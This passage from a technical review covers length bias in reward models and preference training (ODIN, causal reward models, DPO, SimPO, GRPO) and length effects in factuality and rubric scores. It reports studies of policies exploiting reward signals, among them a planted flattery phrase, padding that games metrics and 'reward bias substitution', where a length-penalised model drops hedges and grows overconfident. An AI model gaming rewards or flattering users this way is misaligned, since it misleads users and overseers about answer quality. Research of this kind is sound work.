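Across 33 reward models, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.1 points on average when the researchers applied the curve on top of a length penalty, and no model lost more than about a point. The average size of the correlation between reward and length was 0.29 before any correction, 0.21 with the penalty alone and 0.02 with the curve alone. In training, using the corrected scores instead of the original ones to choose which of its own answers a model learned from raised the length-controlled win rate by about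 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B.

All of this assumes that true quality is, on average, the same at every length. This fails for pairs like the ones Soumik used, where the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the complete one. It can also fail across prompts, because the curve combines answers to all prompts. Suppose answers to factual questions average 50 words and a reward of 1, essays average 500 words and a reward of 3, and length doesn't affect reward within either group. A line through the two averages rises by 2 points over 450 words. Subtracting it makes a 600-word essay score 0.44 points lower than a 500-word essay of the same quality, so the correction introduces a preference for shorter essays into a model that had no length bias.

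Lamparth and colleagues found something like this when they applied the correction to five reward models in 2026. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four recent reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics, all five models ended up favouring longer solutions. Harder problems probably have longer solutions and lower rewards, which would make the pooled curve slope downwards and the correction add reward for length. After the correction, one reward model's best-scoring solution was right 3.6 percentage points less often. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

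### Independence and curved relations

Zero correlation is a weak requirement even when the comparison is fair. If very short and very long answers both get low rewards, the correlation may be zero although reward clearly depends on length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, therefore require the whole distribution of rewards to be the same at every length. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual loss:

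loss = preference loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(rewards in one bin, rewards in the other)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ. It uses the function, within a certain class, whose average differs most between them. If two bins have the same average reward but different spreads, for example, the average of the squared reward would reveal the difference.

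Wang and colleagues call this a causal reward model because their ideal is a reward that wouldn't change if the same answer had a different length. Nobody can observe the same answer at two lengths, so they enforce independence from length instead. Under their causal assumptions, an ideal reward is independent of length, but this independence doesn't guarantee that a reward is ideal.

They also tried a version that applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. Long preferred answers must then score like short preferred answers, but if most preferred answers are long, long answers can still have a higher average reward. This version therefore keeps some of the relation between length and preference, which the first version removes entirely.

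Policies trained with either version had better win rates at a given length than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The researchers present this result as curves, without a summary figure. Their test on flattery is easier to interpret because they planted the bias themselves. They added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the rest. After ordinary RLHF, for 93% of test prompts, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. This fell to 63% with a single penalty for all answers and 20% with separate penalties for preferred and rejected ones. For length, no one knows how much of the relation is spurious, so a low correlation can't be checked against a right answer.

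Zhao and colleagues focus on how reward varies with length, because in their reward model it levelled off beyond about 100 tokens. If the bias adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of 0.01 points per token is right for answers up to that length. But it takes 3 points from a 300-token answer that gained only 1 point from the bias.

To learn this shape, they first train an ordinary reward model, with its length bias. They then train a small network that sees only an answer's length and tries to produce numbers that correlate as strongly as possible with the rewards. Finally, they continue training the reward model with a new loss:

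loss = preference loss + |correlation of the reward with the small network's output|

Training alternates between the two models, eight steps at a time. If the reward model starts to depend on length in a new way, the small network can learn that dependence and the next round can remove it. The correlation in the loss is linear, but the network's output is nonlinear, so the method can remove a nonlinear dependence on length.

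Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a length penalty and with ODIN, using Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with raters who had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. It also gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model, with average characters in brackets, when the reward model picks the best of eight answers and when it labels the pairs of answers used to train a policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

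| Reward model | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Best of eight | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% (638) | 58.6% (1,089) |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% (620) | 57.7% (980) |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% (512) | 58.9% (1,044) |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% (543) | 62.2% (757) |

Bias fitting reduced the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 points to 8, while ODIN reduced it only to 19. Overall accuracy barely changed, because losses on one kind of pair nearly cancelled gains on the other. ODIN's advantage over a simple length penalty was small here, and with Gemma 2 9B it was under one point in both uses. The penalty and ODIN were both rivals to Zhao and colleagues' own method, so the researchers had no reason to favour the penalty.

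### How much of the length effect to remove

Every method described so far aims for zero correlation between reward and length, except the version of Wang and colleagues' method with separate penalties. Zhao and colleagues admit that this may be the wrong target. They suggest that true preferences may correlate positively with length, because people often prefer detailed answers to vague ones and sometimes ask for long answers.

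If longer answers tend to contain more useful content, a reward model trained to ignore length will also ignore some of that content. Suppose the amount of useful content in an answer has a correlation of 0.5 with its length. A reward with no linear relation to length can't reflect the part of useful content that length predicts, which is 0.5², or 25%, of the variation. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 64%. Two answers that differ in length because one covers more of the question would get rewards that are too close together or in the wrong order.

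Preference data can't show how large this loss is, because the labels don't record why raters chose the longer answer. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overcorrection. In the first, the correction is too strong, and applying less of it solves the problem. In the second, length carries real information, and a weaker correction generally isn't enough because any correction removes some of that information along with the bias. Huang and colleagues' method can apply only part of the correction, but someone still has to decide how much.

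The desired length also depends on the prompt. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the method adds a prompt analyser that adjusts the reward's weighting to suit each prompt. In the earlier example, such an analyser could apply a strong correction to the question about Australia and almost none to the request for tyre instructions. According to Fein and colleagues, the same paper found that earlier methods often overcorrect and hurt the final policy. However, Lamparth and colleagues list this method among five published methods that made true reward fall in at least one reported setting.

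An analyser of this kind must infer how long an answer the user wants. This is easy for a prompt that includes "in under 50 words" but hard for one like "tell me about tyres". If the analyser is trained on ordinary preference labels, it has the same difficulty as the reward model.

Fein and colleagues use an experiment to supply the missing information. They take the concise and wordy correct solutions from their mathematics test and record the reward model's internal representation of each one just before it becomes a score. Subtracting the average for concise solutions from the average for wordy ones gives a direction that stands for wordiness. If p is this direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the representation of a new answer, the corrected representation is

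h − (p · h) p

This removes the part of h that lies along p and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if p = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). The reward model then calculates its score as usual, without retraining.

Because both solutions are correct, there is better reason to think the difference the method removes is unwanted than a raw correlation would give. The method can also correct bias in either direction, including that of recent reward models that penalise wordy solutions. With 64 candidate answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, it reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and score across five reward models from 0.10 to 0.04, and raised the length-controlled win rate for four of them. It did better than Huang and colleagues' curve on both measures. The share of mathematics problems where the top-scoring solution was correct rose from 62.1%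 to 62.8%, but average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

These changes are small, partly because the recent models had little length bias left to remove. The method also needs suitable pairs. For the AlpacaEval test, the researchers built a new direction from AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, and open-ended writing has no answer key to confirm that a wordier version is no better. The comparison with Huang and colleagues' curve isn't fully independent, since Fein and Lamparth worked on both of the papers that found fault with it. Lamparth and colleagues' retest did judge Fein and Lamparth's own method by the same standard, and the method improved results for four of the five reward models.

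### Judges with a length bias of their own

Most of these results depend on a language model judge, and a judge biased toward long answers favors whichever policy writes more. GPT-4 preferred Shen and colleagues' shorter answers to those of ordinary RLHF 60% of the time, and human raters gave nearly the same figure. A preference for length would have counted against the new method, so GPT-4's result is more convincing than it would be for a method that lengthened answers.

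To address this problem, Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings, plotted each one's GPT-4 score against its average length, and compared the best scores at each length. Above 210 tokens, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with ordinary reward models, although the researchers had used more computing power to tune the ordinary ones. Eight students then compared answers from policies with similar average lengths, at roughly 220, 238 and 265 tokens, and preferred ODIN's at all three. Their instructions listed brevity among the criteria, but matching the average lengths limits how much this could have helped either side.

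Huang et al. and Zhao et al. rely mainly on the length-controlled win rate, which is unreliable when two systems' answers barely overlap in length. Zhao et al. also report the raw win rate, which rose from 73.8% to 76.4% for the best of eight answers even though the average answer became shorter. Since both measures rose, the improvement probably isn't an artefact of the length correction. It could still depend on the judge, because some of the judges in Soumik's test favoured padding and others didn't.

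Tests with known answers don't need a judge. Huang and colleagues found that training Gemma 2 9B on uncorrected rewards lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.7 to 55.3, and that both the length penalty and their curve reduced this loss. Chen and colleagues found little difference between ODIN and an ordinary reward model on four benchmarks, apart from a gain of under one point on a test of truthfulness. Such tests can show that training has harmed a model, but most of them don't measure whether an answer is needlessly long.

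### When the policy finds another shortcut

Training a policy on a corrected reward still favors the easiest ways to raise that reward. If longer answers no longer raise it, another surface feature may. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and produced it with an ordinary length penalty. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model against a recent Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each run with four random seeds.

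As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. A score for how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is useless, fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

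A plausible explanation is that the training discouraged hedging. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds about ten tokens, for which the strongest penalty deducts 0.8 points. Reward models already score answers lower when they contain such phrases. When Fein and colleagues put one in front of correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by 22.6% on average. Dropping the hedge therefore reduces the length penalty and raises the reward model's score. This explains the confidence better than the wrong answers, which may have become more common for some other reason, such as having less room to work out a reply.

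This penalty would have seemed successful if judged only by length, or only by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which didn't change. Flattery didn't change significantly either, although Lamparth and colleagues had reason to suspect that it might. They analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so a penalty on length could favour agreement in some settings.

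There is less evidence about formatting. When Huang and colleagues applied their correction to markdown features instead of length, correcting for the number of lists raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1.9 points on average. Reward models therefore have a formatting bias, which correcting for length alone may not remove. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether removing the length bias makes a policy use more lists, but it might, since lists and length tended to go together in Chatbot Arena's votes.

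Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. For twelve, the published results showed that the trained policy had improved but not what else had changed, and none included a measure of the policy's confidence. The researchers recommend testing a corrected reward model on at least two starting policies, either by training them briefly or selecting the best of several answers, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. They add that a clean result would cover only the measured features, because the policy could have moved to an unmeasured one.

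## Length inside the training objective: DPO and GRPO

Many developers train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so they have no reward to correct. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales. Solving that formula for the reward gives

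reward(y) = β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β × log Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the model it started from, and Z is the rescaling constant for the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is

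σ( β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) )

where σ is the logistic function from AlpacaEval's regression. The difference inside the outer brackets is the *margin*. Training changes the policy until the margins fit the collected labels.

DPO can learn the raters' preference for length, just as a reward model can. But the formula itself may add to the bias.

### How the number of tokens affects the margin

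The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so each half of the margin is a sum over tokens. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that a longer answer has more terms in its sum.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of every token in both answers by 0.05. If the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, β times the total increase is 1.5 for the preferred answer and 0.5 for the rejected one. The margin is 1, so the predicted chance that the rater picks the preferred answer is 73%. If the lengths are swapped, the margin is −1 and the chance is 27%. The policy can therefore fit a pair with a long winner by making every token in both answers slightly more probable, but to fit a pair with a short winner it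 has to learn what makes that answer better.

Lu and colleagues argue that long preferred answers also dominate the updates, because they contribute more tokens. That is true at the start of training, when every margin is zero. But DPO multiplies each pair's update by σ(−margin). In the example above, this factor is 0.27 for the pair with the long preferred answer and 0.73 for the pair with the short one. The smaller factor partly offsets the effect of the extra tokens, so we can't predict from the formula alone how much longer the answers will get.

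*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO tends to make the policy write the longer answer when that answer is preferred. When the shorter answer is preferred, DPO mostly makes the policy avoid the longer one, which doesn't guarantee that it will write the shorter one.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, SamPO, picks the same number of tokens at random from each answer and sums only those. With answers of 300 and 100 tokens, it uses 100 from each. They report that this reduced verbosity and improved results by 5% to 12% over DPO.

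### A length penalty that needs no reward model

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put a length penalty into the objective before deriving the DPO formula. They start from the reward minus α times the number of tokens, written |y|, with the usual KL penalty. The best policy is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( (r(y) − α|y|) / β ) / Z

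Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z + α|y|

When this goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, Z cancels as before and one new term remains:

σ( margin + α( |y_w| − |y_l| ) )

Subtracting a penalty from the reward adds a term here because the reward r explains the raters' choices, including any preference they have for length. The new term accounts for some of that preference, leaving less for the policy to learn. With α = 0.01, a winner that is 100 tokens longer than the loser adds 1 to the expression. Before the policy has learned anything, the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and the pair's weight in the first update falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

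The sign of the new term is easy to get wrong. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, which used the method as a baseline, mentions having to reverse it. Zhao, Winata and colleagues summarise the method as subtracting α|y| from DPO's own reward, which would make the sign negative and give long winners more weight. The derivation above supports the plus sign.

Park and colleagues tested the penalty on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. In their dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, and in their Reddit summaries the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Although these gaps were small, ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the penalty, average length stayed much closer to that of the starting model. With GPT-4 as judge, win rates against the preferred answers in the data rose slightly for dialogues and fell slightly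 for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

A strong KL penalty also keeps answers short, so the researchers compared it with a length penalty at similar average lengths. Runs with a length penalty and a weak KL penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogues and nearly 15% higher on summaries than runs with only a strong KL penalty. Penalising length directly keeps answers short with less loss of quality than holding the policy close to its starting point.

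Their measurements during training suggest that DPO learns length first. Within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data, ordinary DPO's answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. Its win rate peaked at that point, but its answers kept getting longer. With the length penalty, the win rate rose throughout two passes and ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with answers little more than half as long. This resembles Singhal and colleagues' finding that reward models learn most from pairs in which length predicts the preferred answer.

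The bias was also hard to detect in the training data. DPO's implied reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in that reward on answers the trained policies wrote.

A more recent method estimates the raters' bias instead of fixing α in advance. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a bias term for each rater when one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. In tests on 30,847 judgements by 227 people, it removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused in models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, with no loss in judged quality.

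Ferrara and colleagues also prove that their method faces the limit that Lamparth and colleagues described for reward models. The votes can show that one rater favours length more than another, but they can't show whether long answers are better or the raters all share a bias towards length. Ferrara and colleagues therefore choose a default, in which the policy keeps the starting model's tendency to write long answers, and let developers set a different target.

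### Averaging over tokens

Another option is to remove the sum. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's reward with the average log probability per token:

reward(y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y)

SimPO trains with the length normalisation that translation systems used in beam search. It also drops the reference model and requires the preferred answer's score to exceed the rejected answer's by at least a fixed amount, γ.

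Without a reference model, the sum of an answer's token log probabilities would be a poor reward. If two answers both average −1 per token, one with 100 tokens totals −100 and one with 200 totals −200. When a rater prefers the longer one, training has to raise its total by more than 100 relative to the other to rank them correctly. This is less of a problem in DPO because the reference model's log probability also falls with length, and subtracting it cancels much of the difference. SimPO uses the average log probability per token, which gives both answers the same reward.

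Removing the normalisation shows how much SimPO depends on it. The table gives length-controlled win rates for two versions of Mistral 7B, one trained from the base model and one from a model that already followed instructions. The last column gives the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability per token, measured on the first version.

| Training | From base model | From instruction model | Correlation with length |
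|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 0.59 |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 0.34 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% | 0.82 |

Without the normalisation, the models wrote long, repetitive text. But a lower correlation doesn't guarantee shorter answers. SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval were shorter than DPO's in one of four set-ups and longer in the other three, by up to 26%. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was higher than its raw one in three set-ups but lower in the fourth, the instruction-tuned Mistral, at 32.1% against 34.8%. Meng and colleagues nevertheless say the length-controlled rate is always higher, and argue from this that SimPO exploits length very little.

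Zhao, Winata and colleagues tested averaging on its own by adding it to ordinary DPO while keeping the reference model. For Llama 3 8B, average answer length fell by 10% and the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, while the raw win rate barely changed. Removing averaging from their final method did more harm than removing any other component.

### Putting the length in the instruction

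SimPO and the penalty from Park and colleagues both change a policy's default response length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* instead trains a policy to write to the length the user asks for. On its length-limited version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4o broke the limit on 39.0% of instructions, Claude 3 Opus on 37.0% and Mistral Large on 17.6%. These were leading models in the first half of 2024, and their developers had presumably trained them on few examples with explicit length limits.

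The training method builds new preference pairs from old ones by adding a word limit to the prompt. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 words and the rejected one has 120. One new prompt sets the limit at 210 words, which both answers meet, so the preference stays the same. Another sets it between 120 and 200, so the original winner breaks the limit and becomes the loser. If the original winner was the shorter answer, it wins under both limits. DPO then trains the policy on both the old and new pairs.

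The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. An answer over the limit loses automatically, so the last column shows the win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit.

| Training | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13% |
| DPO with Park and colleagues' penalty (α = 0.1) | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14% |
| DPO with length instructions | 7.1% | 13.6% | 15% |

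The win rate tripled, but nearly all of the gain came from obeying the limit. Among answers that met it, the three policies did about equally well. The length penalty made answers shorter without making the policy much better at meeting a limit. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth, the ordinary DPO policy broke almost all of them, the penalised policy did little better, and the policy trained on length instructions still broke fewer than 10%.

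When the prompt set no length limit, this policy averaged 220 words on AlpacaEval, compared with 211 for ordinary DPO. So the training gave users control over length but barely changed the default length. A developer who wants concise answers by default still has to decide how long they should be.

### GRPO and long wrong answers

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A program gives an answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong, so no rater or reward model can favour length. Yet answers often grow much longer during this training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became the best-known example, and many researchers took the longer answers as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length.

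Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that some of the growth may come from the training formula, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of G answers and gives each one an *advantage*, its reward relative to the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then maximises

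(1/G) × sum over answers of [ (1 / length of answer i) × sum over its tokens of (A_i × ratio) ]

where the ratio compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the answer was sampled. GRPO also limits how far the ratio can move the policy in one step. A positive advantage makes an answer's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

GRPO's length bias comes from dividing each answer's loss by its length. If half the answers in a group are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. A wrong answer with 100 tokens then gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one with 1,000 tokens gets 0.001, so among wrong answers the policy shifts towards long ones. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones, because they get more encouragement per token.

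SimPO's updates also divide by answer length, so they should discourage each token of a long rejected answer less than each token of a short one. This may help explain why models trained with SimPO often wrote longer answers than models trained with DPO, though Meng and colleagues didn't test it.

Liu and colleagues show that a correct calculation does not divide by the answer's length. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which average accuracy rises fastest, is the advantage times a sum, not an average. Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides every answer by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy.

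Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five erroneously divide by length, which PPO's published formula does not do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and averaging is harmless.

They compared the two formulas by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. With both, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Answers kept growing with GRPO after the gains in reward had slowed, but their length levelled off with Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and was about as accurate. GRPO also lengthened the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more than Dr. GRPO did.

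These results fit the explanation, but Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. The comparison therefore can't show how much each removal contributed to the change.

### Disagreement over the right denominator

Other researchers divide by the total number of tokens in the group. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) calls this version "length-rectified", and DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, also uses it. The next table compares the three formulas on two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1, when the group has 4,000 tokens in total and Dr. GRPO's constant is 3,000. The table leaves out the division by G.

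| Formula | Divides by | Penalty per token, 100-token answer | Penalty per token, 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Length of the answer | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| DAPO | Tokens in the group | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant | 0.00033 | 0.00033 |

Only the comparison within each row matters, because the learning rate can make up for a difference in overall size. DAPO and Dr. GRPO both give the tokens of the two answers equal weight, but DAPO gives each token less weight in a group whose answers are long.

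*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, attributes length bias to giving every token equal weight. It recommends averaging within each answer first, as GRPO does, which would restore the term that Liu and colleagues removed. The guide is right that a long answer has more total influence when all tokens count equally. But it also says that equal weighting reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, and the table shows that this happens only when the formula divides by the answer's own length.

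*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) raises a more serious objection. It accepts the analysis but argues that the bias does little harm in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. GRPO does guarantee a balance of this kind, since subtracting the group's mean makes the advantages sum to zero, but this doesn't stop right answers from getting shorter while wrong ones get longer. Average length could stay the same even as more and more tokens were wasted on wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues saw the clearest improvement in the wrong answers.

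*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) provides some independent evidence of such a gap. It tracked the lengths of right and wrong answers while training a small Qwen3 model with several methods. With GRPO, wrong answers became much longer than right ones. Hard questions could produce the same pattern, because they call for longer attempts and those attempts fail more often. But the paper singles out GRPO and one other method as having a large gap, and if the gap varies with the training method, difficulty is less likely to be the whole explanation.

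According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO reduces length bias but makes updates noisier. One likely reason is that it no longer divides by length, so a few very long answers can dominate an update.

The problem recurs in group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a successor to GRPO. GSPO uses one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token, but it still averages over length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* finds that the bias affects GSPO more than GRPO. *ReSPO* (2026) describes another effect of length on GSPO's ratio, an observation it credits to Shen and colleagues. For an answer with T tokens, GSPO takes the T-th root of the ratio to stop it from becoming extreme. Suppose each token's log probability has risen by 0.01 on average since sampling. A 100-token answer is then about 2.7 times as probable as before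 and a 1,000-token answer about 22,000 times, but GSPO gives both a ratio of 1.01.

### Telling needless length from useful reasoning

Long reasoning can still be useful, for example when a model notices a mistake and starts again. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, answers grew along with the reward even under Dr. GRPO, whose formula no longer favours long wrong answers, so that growth may well have been useful. Answers grew further under GRPO without a comparable gain in reward, and this extra length is better evidence of an artefact of the formula.

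The content of the answers is a less reliable guide to what reinforcement learning taught the model. Researchers had pointed to phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" as signs that it had taught DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues found such phrases in the base model's answers, before any reinforcement learning. The phrases became more frequent after training, but answers that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate.

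A length penalty is simple to add, but in GRPO it can sharply reduce the advantage of long correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses a reward that gives a correct answer 1 minus a small amount per token and a wrong answer 0. Suppose the penalty is 0.0005 per token and only two of eight answers are correct, one with 500 tokens and one with 1,500. Their rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, and the group's mean is 0.125. The longer correct answer therefore has an advantage of only 0.125 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

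The advantage is low because the six wrong answers count as having zero length, which lowers the group's average length penalty. *Think Dense, Not Long* argues for comparing a right answer's length only with other right answers. The longer answer would then be 500 tokens above average and have an advantage of 0.5, four times as high. The difference is largest when few answers are right, and in those cases a long solution may be the only kind that works.

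## Rubric and factuality scores for long answers

Unlike mathematics problems, medical questions and requests for biographies have no final result that a program can check, so developers often have a language model check the answer point by point. For a factuality score, the model checks each claim in the answer and counts the true ones. For a rubric score, it is given a list of things a good answer should contain and counts how many the answer includes. Factuality scores are a form of precision and rubric scores are mostly a form of recall, so one would expect them to have the same biases as BLEU and ROUGE.

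### Counting supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked chatbots for short biographies and split each one into atomic facts, much like the atomic content units used to score summaries. A fact counts as supported if Wikipedia backs it up, and the score of an answer is

FActScore = supported facts / facts in the answer

A system's score is the average over all the prompts it doesn't decline to answer.

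Min and colleagues point out that a system can score higher by declining more often or by writing fewer facts. Their examples include a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she became queen. They also found that facts near the end of an answer were much less accurate than facts near the start. A system could therefore probably raise its score by stopping early, though this is inferred from the scoring formula and the pattern of errors, not tested with shortened answers.

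In practice, the systems with the shortest answers didn't score highest. When people checked the facts, InstructGPT averaged 26 facts per answer and scored 42.5%, ChatGPT averaged 35 and scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 41 and scored 71.5%. But systems with similar scores can give very different numbers of facts. In a later automatic comparison, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both scored about 40%, although Alpaca gave 17 facts per answer and Vicuna 46. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of declined prompts alongside the score.

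The FActScore software also has a length penalty. Its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, describes a penalty that lowers the score of any answer with fewer than 10 facts, or about two sentences. Unlike BLEU's brevity penalty, it uses the same threshold for every subject, from a minor footballer to a head of state. An answer with only 10 facts still gets a perfect score if all of them are correct. According to the documentation, the penalty usually doesn't change the ranking of systems. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, defines the score as the plain ratio of supported facts to total facts.

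### F1@K and the choice of K

Wei and colleagues introduced a score in 2024 that also rewards an answer for containing enough. *VERISCORE* (2024), which adopted it, gives the formula. If S of an answer's N claims are supported, then

precision = S / N

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

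Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and another makes 60, of which 45 are supported. At K = 64, the short answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/64, or 0.16, which gives an F1@K of 0.27. The long answer has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 45/64, or 0.70, which gives an F1@K of 0.73. The table also shows results for two smaller values of K.

| Answer | FActScore | K = 10 | K = 32 | K = 64 |
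|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 claims supported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 45 of 60 claims supported | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The short answer scores higher if K is 13 or less and lower if K is above 13, so whoever sets K decides how long a good answer should be.

When S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K). This is ROUGE's F1 with K in place of the reference's length, so the same rule applies: extra claims raise the score if their precision is more than half the current score. For an answer that scores 0.27, they need a precision of only about 14%. Adding 20 claims to the short answer, just four of them true, raises its score from 0.27 to 28/94, or 0.30, although 16 of its 30 claims are now false. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise further, and more claims help only if they are more accurate than the answer's average.

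VERISCORE sets K separately for each kind of prompt, at the median number of claims in the tested models' answers. If the models become wordier, K rises and the same short answer gets lower recall. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses F1@K to evaluate long answers, explains that nobody can list every fact an open-ended answer ought to contain. The formula therefore counts true claims up to K, whether they are useful to the reader or trivial. These effects follow from the arithmetic, but how strongly they affect published rankings is a separate question.

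### How a checklist rewards inclusion

A rubric does list what the reader wanted. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each with criteria written by physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* puts the number of distinct criteria at 48,562, or about ten per conversation. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring rule. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do, and

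score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

The benchmark's score is the average over conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 10 points for saying when to seek urgent care, 6 for asking the child's age and 4 for advice about fluids, and it subtracts 8 for recommending aspirin. An answer that covers urgent care and fluids gets 14/20, or 0.70. If it also asks the child's age, it gets 1.00. Adding paragraphs about the history of thermometers leaves the score at 1.00, because the denominator is fixed, as in ROUGE recall. Extra text lowers the score only if it meets a negative criterion.

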